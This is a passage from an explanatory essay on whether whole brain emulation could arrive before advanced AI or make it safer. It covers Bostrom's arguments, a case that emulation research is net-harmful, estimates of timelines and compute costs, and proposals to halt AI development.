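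That estimate could be far too low if neuroscience is about to become more useful. Nobody has had a complete mammalian connectome or reliable rules for long-term plasticity, so AI developers have had little to borrow. Some investors evidently expect this to change. Flourish, which reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026), is reverse-engineering real neurons to build AI that needs only as much power as a laptop, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). That round is more than ten times the memo's estimate of annual world spending on emulation.

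Universities are also choosing models that need less biology than an emulation. Stanford plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article adds that the twin's usefulness and feasibility are still in question.

Language models reached their present abilities with almost no help from brain scans, so AI is likely to come before emulation even if emulation research produces nothing AI developers can use. This is a simpler argument for Bostrom's conclusion than the one he gave. Neuromorphic AI matters more to the question of whether anyone should try to speed up emulation.

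### Bostrom on promoting emulation

In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom asks whether people who worry about controlling AI should support emulation as a safer alternative. He considers three possible advantages and doubts all of them to some degree:

- People understand human abilities better than those of a new AI. But knowing what a person can do doesn't tell anyone how that person will respond to being enhanced, and careful programmers might design an AI to be easier to predict.
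- An emulation might inherit human motives. But copying them could require a very accurate emulation, and humans can be selfish and cruel, especially if somebody gives them enormous power.
- Emulations might become superintelligent more gradually. He thinks this is possible but unclear, and a slower change could leave several rival powers competing, which has its own dangers.

He then points out that emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. Mature AI would be the more powerful technology, so a world that built emulations first would face a second transition when AI arrived. If e is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and a is the chance that AI later does so in a world that already has emulations, the total risk is:

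e + (1 − e) × a

Suppose that AI developed without emulations carries a 30 percent risk and emulation itself carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 22 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that emulations would have to make AI considerably safer just to offset their own risk.

Bostrom thinks emulations might find AI easier to control than biological humans would, because they would be closer to it in speed and number. The first group to build emulations could also use its lead to work on safety. If its emulated researchers ran at 100,000 times human speed, a six-month lead would give them 50,000 years of subjective time. At five times human speed, which current chips might allow, they would have two and a half years. They could still work in parallel, but most of the advantage in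 Bostrom's example depends on hardware that nobody knows how to build.

The worst outcome, in his view, would be an emulation programme that produced neuromorphic AI instead. Its builders could assemble parts copied from the brain without understanding the whole system, and the resulting AI would not have human motives by default. A person might rank emulation first, ordinary AI second and neuromorphic AI last, and still do best by not pursuing emulation.

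He concludes that promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who believes that humans are very unlikely to learn to control AI; that neuromorphic AI, rival powers and the second transition are not too worrying; that emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway; and that superintelligence should come neither very early nor very late. The assumption about similar arrival times was a reasonable guess in 2014. It is now the hardest of the four to defend, because a modest push can't change the order of two technologies that are decades apart.

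### Is the research harmful?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, turns Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI into a general case against the research. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, because an emulated person could improve themselves and help protect humanity from AI. But the author argues that researchers will first have to learn to model single neurons, small circuits and animal brains, and that AI companies will take whatever is useful from that work.

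On this view, solving from 5 to 95 percent of the problem does harm, and only solving nearly all of it does good. The author's example is an emulated mouse. While its builders work towards emulating a human, somebody else could copy the mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it as an AI.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology would make matters worse. Training a model to be capable is easier than making it work like a human brain, so each trained part could add ability while making the model less human. The author also doubts that secrecy would help, since a project large enough to succeed would be hard to keep secret.

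In the comments, one critic argues that mapping wiring is different from working out how the cortex learns. Scientists have already published thousands of studies of the mouse cortex, and a connectome is a snapshot that reveals little about learning. However, it could help them understand the older brain areas behind innate drives such as compassion, which might help give AI good motives. The author partly accepts this exception. It seems right for a project that only maps wiring, but a working emulation would also need the rules of learning, which an AI company would want.

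Another commenter says that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brains, so leaks hardly matter. The author answers that emulation is worth building only if human brains have some important ability that AI lacks. If they do, the people building emulations will at some point put that ability into a computer, where others could take it.

This is a good reply to people who want emulation for its intelligence. It is weaker against those who want it for human values, since an emulation's motives could be useful even if AI were already smarter. The harm is also very uncertain. It is tiny if the memo's estimate of a day per $100 million is roughly right, but the memo also discusses a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and moves AI forward by five years. Small projects probably do little harm on average, with some chance of doing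 a lot.

### The hope for trusted human minds

Supporters of emulation often want to use it to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host presents Dalrymple's plan as a way to run human alignment researchers faster instead of slowing AI down. A copy of a trusted person's mind might deserve more trust than a language model.

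Dalrymple's reason is that a network trained to imitate words or brain activity can match its training data and then behave differently in a new situation. An emulation copies the physical causes of behaviour, so its builders can predict what it will do from the mechanism. In the same discussion, Sandberg adds that human minds usually go wrong in ways that people recognise.

Both points depend on an accurate copy. The memo warns that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even an accurate emulation would be in a situation no human has faced, perhaps with thousands of copies of itself and great influence over the future. The memo adds that developers can inspect and test language models much more thoroughly than they can people, and that anyone can study human values by asking living humans, without killing them. Schons began his research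 hoping that emulation could make AI safer, but says he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

### If advanced AI came first

Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but some of the work takes time however clever the researchers are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Stage | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
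|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons behave and learn | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Researchers have to scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour |
| Scanning a human | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks |

The stages mostly have to happen in order. They add up to between 7 and 20 months, although the memo gives about six months as the very optimistic total and more than twelve as the realistic one.

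Even twenty months may be too short. A three-month scan would need about four times as many microscopes as a one-year scan, which by the memo's figures means about 64,000 machines of a kind that nobody has yet built. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Researchers would also need time to check for slow changes in personality and memory, and cautious ones would test a monkey before killing a human volunteer. Very good simulations of synapses might replace some of the laboratory work, but they now cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement.

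Schons makes a similar argument about AI before AGI. Such AI can trace neurons and write software, but the project has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve chemistry, delicate equipment and skills that people learn only by practice.

If AI became superintelligent within a few months of reaching human level, emulation would arrive too late to be the route to superintelligence. If the transition took ten years, emulations could appear during it and contribute, but they would have to compete with the AI systems that had helped to build them.

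### What would an hour of work cost?

At the memo's figures of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, an hour of an emulation's work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. These are 200 and 40 times a senior professional's hourly rate.

The comparison with AI is much worse for emulation. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for, and costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If an emulated person needs four hours to write the same memo, it would cost $32,000 to $160,000. These figures somewhat understate AI's cost, because current models often produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. But even if the model used a hundred times as many tokens, the memo would cost $3 to $9, and emulation would still be thousands of times more expensive.

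Other assumptions are optimistic about emulation. At the higher estimate of 60,000 chips, an hour of emulated work would cost $24,000 to $120,000, and nobody has shown that a human-scale brain model can run even at normal speed.

An owner might still pay for an exceptional mind. At $8,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $16 million, which a company might spend on an irreplaceable scientist. Such demand would pay for a few emulations but not a collective superintelligence.

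Cheaper chips would eventually make emulations competitive with human professionals, but would not help them catch up with AI, which would run on the same chips. Distillation could help emulations more, since an emulated mind that ran on a single H100 would cost only $2 an hour. But anyone who knew how to fit a human-level mind onto one chip could probably build an equally efficient AI, which would not need to simulate the parts of the brain that control breathing and balance. The memo therefore argues that emulations would be worth running only for tasks that need a human, such as representing a particular person's values.

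### What a halt to AI would change

A long halt to other AI development is the clearest way for emulation to come first. Current proposals differ in how much time they would give emulation to develop. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) describes a US bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a proposal for limits that companies could exceed once they had shown adequate safeguards. If such limits rose every year or two, they would do little to help emulation come first, because it needs decades of development.

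A halt that began now would have to last more than twenty years for emulation to come first, even on Schons's optimistic date. Its chance of lasting twenty years would be 36 percent if it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, and 12 percent if it had a 10 percent chance. More money could shorten the wait, and the companies that now spend heavily on AI could easily afford the tens of billions that Schons expects emulation to cost.

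The memo considers a halt that begins much later, after AI has become capable enough to help finish an emulation in about a year. Its author estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months of that year. The money makes a difference only if the halt lasts long enough for the faster project but collapses before the slower one would have finished. With a constant monthly chance of collapse, the probability of this is at most:

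0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent

The author also gives a 1 percent chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would agree to such a halt, and concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile. That conclusion depends heavily on when the halt begins. If it began before AGI, human researchers would have to do most of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the field, so early funding could save years.

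Governments would also have to decide whether a halt covered emulation. A limit on large computing clusters would stop anyone from running a detailed human emulation, which needs tens of thousands of chips. Exempting brain research from a ban would avoid this, but a company could then develop neuromorphic AI and call it neuroscience. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* thinks emulation would be the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. The essay's author replies that emulation research is AGI research, and that its discoveries would make the ban harder to maintain.
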